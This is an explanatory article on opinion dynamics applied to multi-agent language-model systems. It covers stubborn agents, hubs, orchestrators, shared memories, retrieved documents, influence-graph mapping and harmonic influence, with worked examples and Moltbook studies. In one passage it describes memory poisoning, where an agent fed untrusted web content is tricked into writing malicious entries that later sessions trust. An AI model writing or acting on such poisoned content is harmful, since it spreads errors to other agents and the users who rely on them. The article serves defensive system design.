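# Where stubborn agents sit in a network and why hubs are points of capture

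## Stubborn agents, hubs and the influence of position

A stubborn agent is a member of a group that influences the others but never changes its own opinion or behaviour. It may be a person who refuses to change their mind, a program that repeats one answer, or a shared reference document that nobody edits. How far it moves the group depends on its position: how many others read it, whether they read anyone else, and how readily they give way. These questions belong to opinion dynamics, which *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes as the study of how individual beliefs and collective opinion evolve. Physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and social scientists have all worked on the subject, and it has recently become useful in engineering because developers now build software from several language models that read one another's output.

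### Networks, degree and hubs

A network, or graph, consists of nodes and the links between them. In opinion dynamics, a node is anything that holds or supplies an opinion, and a link means that one node can influence another. A node's degree is the number of links it has. In a star network, one central node links to all the others, called leaves, which link only to the centre. A star of four nodes therefore has a centre of degree 3 and three leaves of degree 1. In a complete network, every node links to every other, so all nodes have the same degree. A hub is a node with far more links or readers than most others, and the centre of a star is the extreme case.

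Influence often runs one way, as when many agents read a manual that none of them influences. An influence graph represents this with an arrow from each source to each of its readers, weighted by how much the source influences that reader. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (Boudourides, 2026) draws the arrows in this direction, so a node's outgoing arrows show its readers. A node with many incoming arrows reads many sources but may not influence any other node.

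### The averaging model

In most of the mathematics, an opinion is a number from 0 to 1, such as an agent's confidence that a proposed answer is right. An ordinary agent revises this number after reading others' opinions. In the averaging model, also called the DeGroot model, each ordinary agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it reads.

Suppose the hub in the star of four starts at 1 and the three leaves start at 0. In one update, every agent puts half its weight on its own current opinion and splits the other half equally among its neighbours.

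- The hub moves to ½ × 1 + ½ × (0 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.5.
- Each leaf moves to ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

The group agrees after a single round, at 0.5, although the plain average of the four starting opinions is 0.25. The hub's starting opinion had half of the total weight in the result. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, give the general rule for a connected network of mutual links in which each agent weighs its neighbours equally and nobody is stubborn. An agent's influence on the final consensus is its degree divided by the sum of all the degrees, which is 3/6 for the hub here and 1/6 for each leaf. In a complete network everyone has the same influence.

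Suppose one agent is stubborn at 1 and the ordinary agents all start at 0. If the hub is stubborn, each leaf halves its distance from 1 in every round and reaches 0.94 after four. If a leaf is stubborn, the hub moves only to 0.17 in the first round, because it also gives weight to the two other leaves, which are still at 0. After four rounds the hub has reached 0.38 and the two ordinary leaves 0.24.

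Given enough rounds, though, everybody reaches 1 in both cases. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, show that a lone stubborn agent eventually converts every ordinary agent in its connected part of the network, even without competence or a strong reputation. Baumann, Sokolov and Tyloo (2019), in *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion Formation*, get the same outcome in a continuous-time version of the model, and find that the agent's position governs how closely the others follow it along the way. So in the plain averaging model, a single stubborn agent's position affects how fast the others reach its opinion, but not whether they reach it.

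An opponent changes this. With two stubborn agents pulling in opposite directions, as Baumann and colleagues show, the group never reaches consensus, and the pattern of lasting disagreement depends on where the two sit. In the star, hold the hub at 1 and one leaf at 0. The other two leaves read only the hub, so they settle at 1 and the stubborn leaf converts nobody. Hold two leaves at 1 and 0 instead, with an ordinary hub between them, and the hub and the remaining leaf both settle at 0.5. The leaf that was powerless against a hub gets an even share against another leaf. (Harmonic influence, the total opinion a node gains when it is fixed at 1 and its opponents at 0, puts a number on this.)

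### The voter model

The voter model covers choices between two options, such as which of two tools an agent uses. Every node holds one of two opinions. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) describe the procedure in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*. At each step, a randomly chosen voter copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. A voter whose three neighbours split two to one therefore adopts the majority opinion with probability 2/3 and the minority opinion with probability 1/3. Averaged over many runs, the results follow the averaging model, because the probability that a voter holds an opinion moves towards the average of its neighbours' probabilities. A single run can differ greatly from the average over many runs.

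Physicists call a stubborn agent in this model a zealot. Mobilia and colleagues put equal numbers of zealots on the two sides of a complete network and studied the long-run margin between the camps. With one zealot on each side, every margin from unanimity one way to unanimity the other is equally likely. As the number of zealots grows, the margin clusters around zero, and its spread shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so four times as many zealots halve the spread. The number of ordinary voters has little effect on the spread, so a few zealots can stop a very large group from ever forming a solid majority. When the two sides have unequal numbers of zealots, the average margin in the whole group equals the margin among the zealots. In a population of 1,000, 120 zealots against 60 therefore produce, on average, a two-to-one split.

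Every position in a complete network is the same, so this result concerns only the number of stubborn agents. It still explains why an audit should count the stubborn agents on all sides before it examines their positions.

### Priors and susceptibility

Both models so far let an ordinary agent forget its starting opinion, but real agents mostly do not. A prior is the opinion an agent holds before it hears from anyone, and the agent may stay partly attached to it however long the discussion lasts. Abedini and colleagues take a language model's prior to come from its training, its standing instructions, or both. The Friedkin-Johnsen model extends the averaging model to include priors.

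In a variant of the star example, the only change is that each ordinary agent gives 0.2 of its weight to its prior, 0.4 to its current opinion and 0.4 to its neighbours. Once opinions stop moving, each agent's next opinion equals its current one, so the weight on the current opinion drops out. Rescaled to sum to 1, the remaining weights are one third for the prior and two thirds for the neighbours. The two thirds is the agent's susceptibility, ψ, which is the weight, from 0 to 1, that its settled opinion gives to others rather than to its own prior.

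Settled opinion = (1 − ψ) × prior + ψ × average of what the agent reads

In the notation of Abedini and colleagues, γ is the weight on the prior and α is the share of the remainder that stays on the current opinion, which gives

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α).

With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 this is 0.4/0.6, the two thirds found above. An agent with ψ = 0 never moves from its prior, while at ψ = 1 the prior does not affect where the agent ends up. If γ is zero, ψ equals 1 for every α below 1, so an agent that changes its mind slowly but has no prior to hold on to takes longer to give way but eventually does.

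When agents have priors, a stubborn agent's position affects the group's final opinions as well as how fast the group reaches them. If every ordinary agent has a prior of 0 and a susceptibility of two thirds, a stubborn hub at 1 brings each leaf to 0.67. A stubborn leaf at 1 brings the hub to 0.32 and the other leaves to only 0.21, because it influences them through the hub, whose own prior weakens the effect before theirs weaken it again. The two placements gave the same final result without priors, but here the stubborn hub moves the other leaves about three times as far as the stubborn leaf does.

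Authors use the word "stubborn" differently. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, calls an agent stubborn if it keeps any attachment to its prior, and totally stubborn only if nothing changes its opinion. A partially stubborn agent still revises its opinion, so it is an ordinary agent with a susceptibility below 1. The distinction matters particularly for AI systems, because Abedini and colleagues found that the model with priors closely tracks the beliefs that language-model agents report.

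### Orchestrators, shared memories and retrieved documents

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when it can also act. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool might be a web search or a program that runs code.

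An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes a cycle in which the orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks, hands each subtask to a suitable agent, combines the results, and either starts another round or gives a final answer. In the research system that Anthropic describes, a lead agent creates several subagents that search in parallel and report back to it, and the subagents cannot coordinate with one another. This network is a star with the lead agent at its centre. An orchestrator is therefore a hub, but it need not be stubborn, because it reads its workers' reports and can change course. It becomes stubborn when it holds to a conclusion whatever the workers report.

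Agents also read text that doesn't come from another agent's message. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* lists retrieval, tools and memory as the standard additions to a language model, and two of these can become hubs. A shared memory is a store that several agents read from and write to across tasks. In the product described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the store is a collection of text files that an agent opens like any other folder, and sessions that share the store can read what any one of them writes. A developer can also attach a store as read-only, for instance so that many sessions can consult a set of standards and conventions without being able to change it.

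Document retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, searches a collection of texts for the passages most similar to a query and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. A passage that matches many queries is therefore used in many answers, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

A retrieved document does not update in response to other agents, so its susceptibility in the model is zero and it acts as a stubborn agent until someone edits or deletes it. The same holds for a read-only memory. A writable memory is harder to classify, because it changes with each entry while the agents that consult it may treat it as settled. An anchor is any fixed source that others rely on, whether an agent, a memory store or a document.

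### A correct anchor and a compromised one

There is a good argument for placing an anchor at a hub. A group of ordinary agents with no fixed reference settles on some weighted mixture of its members' starting opinions, including their mistakes. An anchor that is right and that everyone reads pulls them all towards the right answer, and keeps pulling if they start to drift. In the star with susceptibility two thirds, three leaves that start entirely wrong end up two thirds of the way to the truth.

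Users of such products report gains in this direction. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese company Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors in its long-running agents. The figure deserves caution because it is a customer's claim in a vendor's announcement. Rakuten's memory also grew as the agents learned, so the figure is evidence for a shared source and only indirectly for a fixed one.

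The same equations also supply the argument against, because they pull the leaves toward the anchor's opinion whether or not it is true. If the anchor is wrong and the leaves start out right, the leaves end up two thirds of the way to the error. A trusted node is compromised when any attack, error or drift makes it push the wrong opinion. An attacker can cause this without getting inside the hub. Anthropic warns developers that an agent handling untrusted input, such as a fetched web page, can be tricked into writing malicious content to a memory store, which later sessions then read as trusted memory. Compromise can also happen without an attacker. In its research system, Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved.

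Making the ordinary agents harder to persuade does not settle the matter. At a susceptibility of 0.2, a compromised hub moves each leaf only a fifth of the way to the error, but a correct hub moves a mistaken leaf only a fifth of the way to the truth. Abedini and colleagues point to a further cost, which is that agents with strong attachments to their priors find it harder to agree on anything. A designer therefore has to decide where a fixed reference should go and how much influence it should have, with an estimate of the harm if it turns out to be wrong. The work falls into six steps, and each needs the results of the ones before it:

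1. Map the network, with an arrow from every source to everything that reads it, memory stores and documents included.
2. Measure how far a fixed opinion at each position would move the group.
3. Choose the positions for anchors, allowing for the overlap between their readers.
4. Test those choices on the running system, because language-model agents follow the equations only approximately.
5. Estimate the damage if a chosen anchor is compromised, including how long the error would go unnoticed.
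6. Protect the hubs that have to stay, and reduce the influence of those that do not need so much.

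## Mapping who reads whom

An organisation chart shows which agents in a system give work to which others. An influence graph must also include the sources outside the chart whose text the agents act on. Drawing one requires a log of what each agent read, then experiments to measure how much each text influenced the agent.

### Nodes and arrows

Every source and every reader gets a node. An agent is usually both. Memory entries, instruction files and retrieved documents are only sources, but they need nodes too, because a change in any of them can change what an agent does. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes an example on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. The members fetch an instruction file from the platform's server every 30 minutes and act on it. A memory store or document collection needs one node per item, since a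 single node for the whole store would hide an item that accounts for most of the store's influence.

Arrows run from source to reader, as before, but several studies of Moltbook draw them from the commenter to the post's author. A comment is evidence that the commenter read the post, so anyone using this data for an influence graph has to reverse the arrows first.

Loops are common because an orchestrator reads reports from the workers that read its assignments. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026), which presents a method for tracing how values spread between agents, removes these loops by giving each model call its own node. Two agents that speak three times each become six nodes, with arrows that run only forward in time. This suits tracing a single run, but a map of the whole system is easier to read with one node per lasting role.

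The arrows come from a log of each agent's context, which is all the text the model is given when it produces an answer. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), an experiment on simulated social networks, has a good template. Its log records the author, receiver and route of every item an agent saw, which separates what the agent read first-hand from what another agent passed on. The experiment also measured each agent's stance after every round, and agents rarely mentioned that their stance had shifted. An auditor who searched the messages for signs of persuasion would therefore have missed most of it.

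### Estimating a weight

A log shows that an agent read a source. A tester can find out whether the source affected the agent's output by changing only that source, rerunning the task and measuring how much the output changes.

Weight of an arrow = change in the reader's output ÷ change in the source

Suppose a document says that refunds need a manager's approval, and a worker that reads it recommends getting approval in 18 of 20 runs. When the tester swaps in a copy with the opposite rule, the worker recommends getting approval in 10 of 20. If "approval needed" counts as 1 and "not needed" as 0, the document has moved by 1 and the worker by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the arrow has a weight of 0.4.

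*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes methods that delete, replace or neutralise one event, rerun the rest and compare the outcomes. Replacement usually suits an influence graph best because it shows how far the reader follows the source when the source is wrong.

If the tester holds everything else in the reader's context fixed, the experiment measures the direct weight of one arrow. Rerunning the whole workflow measures the total effect, which includes indirect routes. For example, a document may reach an orchestrator directly and also through the report of a worker that read it. The arrows should show direct weights, and a few full reruns can help check the map as a whole.

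*Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) points out that a language model can also give different results on calls with identical contexts, partly because of how the hardware does its arithmetic. The tester therefore needs repeated runs both with the source changed and with it unchanged. In the refund example, the standard error on the weight of 0.4 is about 0.13 with 20 runs in each condition and about 0.04 with 200.

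*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind to measure one agent's effect on another. It separates the effect of instructing an agent to influence its partner from the effect in the runs where the agent actually tries. The same distinction matters for documents and memories, because a document can have a large effect whenever an agent reads it but a small effect overall if few tasks retrieve it.

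Liu and colleagues measured how readily different models follow what they read. They gave a target agent five earlier responses, pushed some of these towards one extreme of a human value such as social power, and scored the target's own answers. The relationship was roughly linear, with an average slope ranging from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma3-27B. This slope corresponds to susceptibility in the averaging model with priors. If the five responses count equally, each arrow's weight is a fifth of the slope, or about 0.06 to 0.12, so a source has less influence on a reader that has many others. The slope also depended heavily on the value being tested. For a single model it was 0.98 on one value and 0.28 on another, so a weight measured on one question may be badly wrong for the next.

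There is some evidence that small probes of this sort find the most influential positions. In *IF-MAP*, Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) changed one agent's prompt at a time in up to ten ways, reran the whole workflow and divided each effect by the size of the change, measured as the distance between numerical representations of the two prompts. They ranked the agents in six workflows by how strongly the system responded. Improving the top-ranked agent's prompt raised performance by an average of 3.81 percentage points, compared with 1.85 for an agent picked at random. The study tested total effects on task performance rather than on opinions, but the ranking problem is much the same.

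Changing one item at a time can miss the effects of redundant items. Suppose a store holds three memories with the same harmful error, and any one of them is enough to mislead the reader. Removing one changes nothing, because the other two remain. *MeClear* (2026) proves that the removal test gives every member of such a group an effect of zero, however large the group. The Shapley value, which averages what an item adds over every order in which the items could arrive, splits the harm equally among them. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a milder case without duplicates, in which a Shapley-type calculation credited two agents with 3 and 11 points, while removing them one at a time gave 0 and 8.

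*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) shows that retrieval records alone, however many are logged, cannot determine the separate values of memories that are always retrieved together. A memory that contributes nothing can even be credited for a useful one retrieved with it. The practical remedy is to search for near-duplicates before changing a memory, and to change them as a group.

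### An invented system with eight parts

This example and its numbers are invented. A company answers customer complaints with an orchestrator, five workers (search, billing, legal, drafting and checking), a shared memory and a document collection. An auditor samples 20 complaints. For each one, the orchestrator assigns work to four of the five workers, then reads their reports and writes the reply. That makes 80 worker contexts and 20 orchestrator contexts, 100 in all.

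The auditor counts the contexts in which each source appears. Every worker takes part in 16 complaints, so its reports reach the orchestrator 16 times, and the orchestrator sometimes forwards them to other workers. The search worker's reports go to 15 other worker contexts, which brings its count to 31. The auditor then estimates a weight for each source by the method above. Multiplying the count by the weight and dividing by 100 gives the source's average direct effect per context.

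| Source | On the organisation chart? | Contexts out of 100 | Weight when read | Average direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Yes | 80 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Refund policy (one document) | No | 47 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Search worker | Yes | 31 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Legal worker | Yes | 22 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Approved wording (one memory entry) | No | 38 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Billing worker | Yes | 24 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
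| Checking worker | Yes | 16 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Drafting worker | Yes | 18 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The orchestrator ranks first, as its designers would expect. A refund policy that nobody thought of as part of the team ranks second. It appears in 47 contexts because it resembles so many of the workers' queries, a tendency called hubness. The memory entry also appears more often than any worker, but its readers give it less weight, and it drops below the search and legal workers once the auditor accounts for this. The auditor can find candidates easily by counting appearances, but needs the experiments to rank them.

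The ranking is only as reliable as the weights. The orchestrator's lead over everything else is secure, but the auditor cannot be confident about second and third place. The refund policy stays ahead of the search worker as long as its weight is above 0.33, and the estimate of that weight is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.13.

The table also gives every context equal weight, although the 20 in which the orchestrator writes the reply matter most to the customer. It omits indirect effects, such as an error in the refund policy that reaches the orchestrator through the billing worker's report. The table therefore lists positions to examine, but measuring each one's influence on the final result takes a further calculation.

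### Designed hubs and actual hubs

Moltbook has supplied most of the public data on large networks of agents. It launched in January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum with topic communities, posts, comments and votes. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) followed 11,874 of its agents for 30 days. The top 1%, about 119 agents, accounted for 29% of all engagement.

They also measured betweenness, which counts how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, use it to find agents that connect otherwise weakly linked parts of the network. For a node v, the formula adds up a fraction for every pair of other nodes:

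Betweenness of v = sum over all pairs of (shortest routes through v ÷ all shortest routes between the pair)

Suppose a network has two groups of five agents, and everyone links to everyone else in their own group. One further agent joins the groups, with a single link to each. Its degree is 2, while the others have 4 or 5, so an auditor who ranked the agents by degree would put it last. But its betweenness is 25, the highest in the network, because all 25 pairs with one member in each group can reach each other only through it.

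Betweenness was also much more concentrated than links on Moltbook. In the agent-to-agent network that Mukherjee and colleagues built, the top 1% held about 46% of all betweenness but only 12% of degree. In a network that links agents to posts, the figures were 58% and 10%. The agent-to-agent links join agents that engaged with the same post at nearly the same time, so they do not show that one agent read the other. An agent with high betweenness in that network took part in several otherwise separate groups, which is a reason to test its influence but does not prove it.

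In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied the platform's first twelve days and linked agents that had posted in the same community. Only four agents ranked in the top ten by both degree and betweenness.

Formal roles were also a poor guide to which agents drew the most discussion. Mukherjee and colleagues list the ten agents that moderated the most communities, the ten that posted and commented most, and the ten whose posts drew the most discussion, and no agent appears on more than one list. The busiest agent wrote more than a thousand posts, while the most discussed agent drew 3,191 comments with three posts. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) also found only a weak correlation (0.25) between how much an agent posted and how many followers it had.

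A hub can also form among agents that are supposed to work in isolation. One coordinator among about 1,200 such agents issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### How maps go wrong

A map drawn from that last system's design would have shown no arrows between agents. Missing a hidden channel is the most serious mapping error, because estimating the weights carefully won't reveal it. Shared files, caches and tools can carry text between agents with no official connection. Logging what arrives in each agent's context catches more of these channels than logging what agents send through approved routes. If two supposedly separate agents keep producing the same unusual statement, the map is probably missing an arrow or a common source.

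Missing data can also hide links. Price and colleagues warn that Moltbook's public interface returned at most 100 comments per post, so their comment network lost links at the most popular posts. Such gaps make the largest hubs look smaller than they are.

Separate nodes may also have one owner. Mukherjee and colleagues found 2,328 agents linked to a single X account belonging to Moltbook's creator, while the next largest account had four. They attribute this to platform maintenance and testing. In their data, the ten agents that drew the most discussion are all linked to that account. If those links are right, ten hubs that look independent share one operator, and a compromise of that operator could affect all ten at once.

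Weights also become outdated. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) built a separate network of Moltbook comments for each day and identified the few agents that stood far above the rest. There were never more than nine, and they kept changing. METR roughly estimates that the share of assignments held by the coordinator it described fell from about 20% to about 5% in two days. A company's internal system should be steadier than either, but a new model, a revised prompt or a new batch of documents can still reorder the hubs. Each weight on a map therefore needs a date, and needs to be measured again after such a change.

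A map can also go wrong by including arrows where agents exchange comments but have no influence on each other. Li, Li and Zhou compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were, and the results were similar for randomly chosen posts from the same day. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 64.6% of the links between comments and posts, the comment neither supported nor disputed what the post said. A map that weighted arrows by the number of comments would therefore show many strong links between agents that were ignoring each other.

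Moltbook's agents do influence one another in some ways. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that hostile early replies led to more conflict later in the same thread. Comparing topics before and after a comment could miss both effects, because the first is on how much an agent writes and the second is on its tone. The weight of an arrow therefore depends on which output the tester measures. For the complaints system, the tester should measure the decision the customer receives. A tester can also estimate weights by fitting an opinion model to the beliefs that agents state, but this too can miss influence that shows only in what agents do.

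## Measuring the influence of a single position

The weights on an influence graph show how far each source moves its direct readers. Those readers also influence others, so a position's effect on the whole group is the sum of its effects along every route. The equations for this sum are linear, and a spreadsheet can solve them for a small system.

### One stubborn agent with no rival

A lone stubborn agent eventually converts a connected group of ordinary agents without priors, whatever its position. Once opinions stop moving, each ordinary agent's opinion is an average of the opinions it reads. An ordinary agent can therefore hold the lowest opinion in the group only if all its sources hold it too. The same applies to their sources, and following the arrows back eventually leads to the stubborn agent, which must also hold the lowest opinion. By the same argument, it holds the highest, so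 everyone agrees with it.

Ghaderi and Srikant point out that several stubborn agents with the same opinion have the same effect. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, extend the mathematics to agents that become harder to persuade over time. The average opinions still settle in the same place if the weights an agent gives to successive messages add up to infinity. An agent that keeps a plain average of everything it has read meets this condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit. If an agent instead uses weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is finite, and an agent that starts at 0 and reads only a stubborn source at 1 levels off at about 0.71.

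A lone source can also fail if it is too weak. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) models bots that push an opinion with limited strength. A single bot shifts the network only if its strength exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the same for every network shape, and the bot's position does not decide whether it succeeds.

Final opinions depend on position when there are rival stubborn agents or when agents have priors. One formula covers both cases, because Ghaderi and Srikant treat each prior as an extra stubborn agent that only one agent listens to.

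### The equilibrium formula

Vassio, Fagnani and colleagues (2013), in *Message Passing Optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality*, write the settled opinions as

x_R = (I − Q11)^(-1) Q12 x_S

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x_S is the list of the stubborn agents' fixed opinions.
- x_R is the list of the ordinary ("regular") agents' settled opinions.
- Q11 is a table of the weights that ordinary agents give to one another, with a row for each reader and a column for each source.
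- Q12 is a similar table of the weights that ordinary agents give to stubborn agents. An agent's row in Q11 and its row in Q12 add up to 1 between them.
- I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The power −1 means the matrix inverse, which does the job of division.

In each round, the ordinary agents' new opinions are Q11 times their old opinions plus Q12 times the stubborn agents' opinions. At equilibrium the new and old opinions are the same, so x_R = Q11 x_R + Q12 x_S. Moving the first term to the left gives (I − Q11) x_R = Q12 x_S, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of I − Q11 gives the formula x_R = (I − Q11)⁻¹ Q12 x_S.

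The inverse exists whenever every ordinary agent has a chain of sources leading back to some stubborn agent. It equals the infinite sum I + Q11 + Q11² + …. The first term gives the stubborn agents' direct effect on their readers, the second adds what arrives through one intermediary, the third adds what arrives through two, and so on. The table of direct effects for the complaints system included only the first term.

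For a small example, put two ordinary agents, A and B, on a line between a stubborn agent at 0 and another at 1. Each ordinary agent gives half its weight to each neighbour. Then Q11 has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere, Q12 has ½ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula gives

(I − Q11)^(-1) Q12 = [ 2/3 1/3 ; 1/3 2/3 ]

In the first row, A's settled opinion gives a weight of 2/3 to the nearer stubborn agent and 1/3 to the other. If the stubborn agent nearer to A holds an opinion of 0 and the other holds 1, A settles at 1/3 and B at 2/3. Each row adds up to 1, so every settled opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn opinions. The ordinary agents' starting opinions do not affect where they settle.

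To apply this to measured weights, an auditor fills in one row for each agent. If a worker's weights on its sources add up to 0.7, the remaining 0.3 goes to the worker's prior. The auditor enters that prior in Q12 as a stubborn agent that only this worker reads.

The formula gives average opinions, and the opinions in a running system may never settle at those averages. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, simulate this same line with agents that meet one at a time. The opinions of A and B keep swinging between the two extremes, while their averages over time approach 1/3 and 2/3. In a simpler case, one ordinary agent moves halfway towards whichever of two opposed stubborn agents it has just met. After many meetings, its opinion is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A tester who measured that opinion only once would learn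 almost nothing about the balance of influence on the agent.

### Random walks and circuits

A random walk gives the same numbers. The walk starts at an ordinary agent and at each step moves to one of the current agent's sources, chosen with probability equal to its weight, until it reaches a stubborn agent. If the stubborn agents' opinions are 0 and 1, the starting agent's settled opinion is the probability that the walk ends at an agent with opinion 1.

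In the voter model, agents copy one source at a time, so we can trace an agent's opinion back to the source it last copied, then to the source that one had copied, and so on. This trace is a random walk that stops at a stubborn agent, because stubborn agents copy nobody. An anchor can therefore protect agents from an opponent. If every route from an agent to the opponent passes through the anchor, every walk stops at the anchor first, and the opponent has no effect on that agent.

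Ghaderi and Srikant describe the group as an electrical circuit. Each link is a wire, and a stronger link conducts better. Each stubborn agent is a terminal at a fixed voltage, and an ordinary agent's opinion is the voltage at its node. Along a chain of equal links between two terminals, the voltage falls in equal steps, which gives 1/3 and 2/3 in the example above. No current flows into a dead-end branch without a terminal, so every node in the branch has the same voltage as the node where the branch joins the rest of the circuit.

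The circuit works only if every link between ordinary agents has the same strength in both directions, so it fails when an agent reads a colleague who never reads it. Agents can still read a fixed document, because the weights a stubborn node would give to its own reading don't affect the result. The random walk and the matrix formula work either way, so they are safer for systems where reading is often one-way.

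### Harmonic influence

An auditor can compare positions by fixing the opinion at each one in turn at 1, holding the existing opponents at 0, and adding up the opinions once they settle. The total is the position's harmonic influence. Rossi and Frasca (2016), in *The harmonic influence in social networks and its distributed computation*, include the fixed node's own opinion of 1 in the total, as do the figures below. Vassio and colleagues leave it out, which lowers every total by 1 but does not change the ranking.

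In a star of six agents, a hub is connected to five leaves, one of which is an opponent at 0. If the hub is at 1, the four free leaves settle at 1 because they are influenced only by the hub. The six values sum to 5, so the mean over all agents, including the opponent, is 5/6, or about 0.83.

If another leaf is at 1 instead, the hub averages one leaf at 0, one at 1 and three that follow the hub. Its settled opinion h therefore satisfies h = (0 + 1 + 3h)/5, which gives h = 0.5. The three free leaves also settle at 0.5, so the total is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 and the mean is 0.5.

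Because the equations are linear, the same figures also measure how much damage a compromised agent would do. Switching the fixed hub from 1 to 0 lowers the group's mean by 0.83, and switching the fixed leaf lowers it by 0.5.

Ranking positions by degree would also have led to the hub, but this method fails on a path. An example is a row of five agents, numbered 1 to 5, with an opponent at position 1.

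- Holding position 2 at 1 cuts the opponent off from everyone else. Positions 3, 4 and 5 settle at 1, and the total is 4.
- Holding position 3 leaves position 2 between a 0 and a 1, so it settles at 0.5 and the total is 3.5.
- Holding position 4 leaves positions 2 and 3 at 1/3 and 2/3, for a total of 3.
- Holding position 5 leaves the others at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, for a total of 2.5.

Positions 2, 3 and 4 all have a degree of 2, but their totals are 4, 3.5 and 3, only because they are at different distances from the opponent. Vassio and colleagues prove that the best position is always next to the opponent in any tree (a connected network without loops) with equally strong links and a single opponent on a leaf.

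When two or more opponents sit on leaves, the best position lies on a route between two of them. If any positions on these routes have three or more links, the best position is one of them. In one example tree, this rule cuts the number of candidates from 22 to 4.

All these rankings assume that the weights and opinions are known. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026) notes that existing work on raising a group's average opinion makes this assumption, and studies how to get the best worst-case result when people's inner opinions are uncertain. A simpler option for an auditor with noisy weights is to recalculate the ranking with weights drawn at random from their error ranges and check whether the top position stays on top.

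### Calculating every position at once

The formula needs a new matrix inversion for each candidate, because holding a different agent fixed changes which agents are ordinary. Vassio and colleagues avoid these repeated inversions with a message-passing algorithm, in which neighbouring nodes exchange numbers until each can compute its own harmonic influence.

The algorithm attaches two numbers to each direction of each link. For the link from i to j, we ignore everything on j's side except j itself.

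- W(i→j) is the opinion that i would settle at if j were at 1.
- H(i→j) is the total opinion on i's side if i were at 1.

If j is at 1, then i is at W(i→j), and every opinion on i's side shrinks by that same factor. That side therefore adds W(i→j) × H(i→j) to j's total. For links of equal strength, the rules are

H(i→j) = 1 + sum of W(k→i) × H(k→i)

W(i→j) = 1 / (1 + sum of (1 − W(k→i)))

where both sums run over i's neighbours k other than j. An opponent always sends 0 for both numbers, and a free leaf always sends 1 for both. A node's harmonic influence is 1 plus the sum of W × H over all its neighbours.

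On the path of five, position 1 sends (W, H) = (0, 0) to position 2. Position 2 then sends (1/2, 1) to position 3, which sends (2/3, 1.5) to position 4, which sends (3/4, 2) to position 5. Position 5's total is 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 2.5, as before. In the other direction, position 5 sends (1, 1), position 4 sends (1, 2) and position 3 sends (1, 3). Position 3 receives (1/2, 1) from position 2 and (1, 2) from position 4, so its total is 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5. Two sweeps along the path, one in each direction, give every position's total.

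The method gives exact answers on a tree, and the number of steps is at most the length of the longest route between two nodes. If no node has very many links, the work grows in proportion to the number of nodes, whereas the work for an earlier method that needed the full map grew with the cube of that number. An orchestrator and its workers form a tree if the workers never read one another's output, but a shared memory that they all read and write adds loops.

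Loops make the algorithm count some influence more than once, because a message can return around a loop as if it came from new agents. Rossi and Frasca prove that the algorithm still converges on any connected network, but generally to the wrong values. These errors affect the ranking of nodes less than the values themselves. In two random networks of 500 nodes, Vassio and colleagues found that the algorithm picked the correct top node, and the average error in a node's rank was below 3 places.

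Communities cause a more specific error. Rossi and Frasca (2018), in *Effects of Network Communities and Topology Changes in Message-Passing Computation*, tested the algorithm on a network of 885 Facebook users with 23,960 links and three main communities. When they ran it on one community alone, the totals were far too high but the ranking was still good. On the whole network, it overestimated the influence of the leaders of the smaller communities and took about 34,000 steps. For a company's system of a few hundred nodes, repeated matrix inversions are quick and exact, so the algorithm is mainly useful for much larger networks or when nobody has a full map of the network.

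### Priors and time limits on the same path

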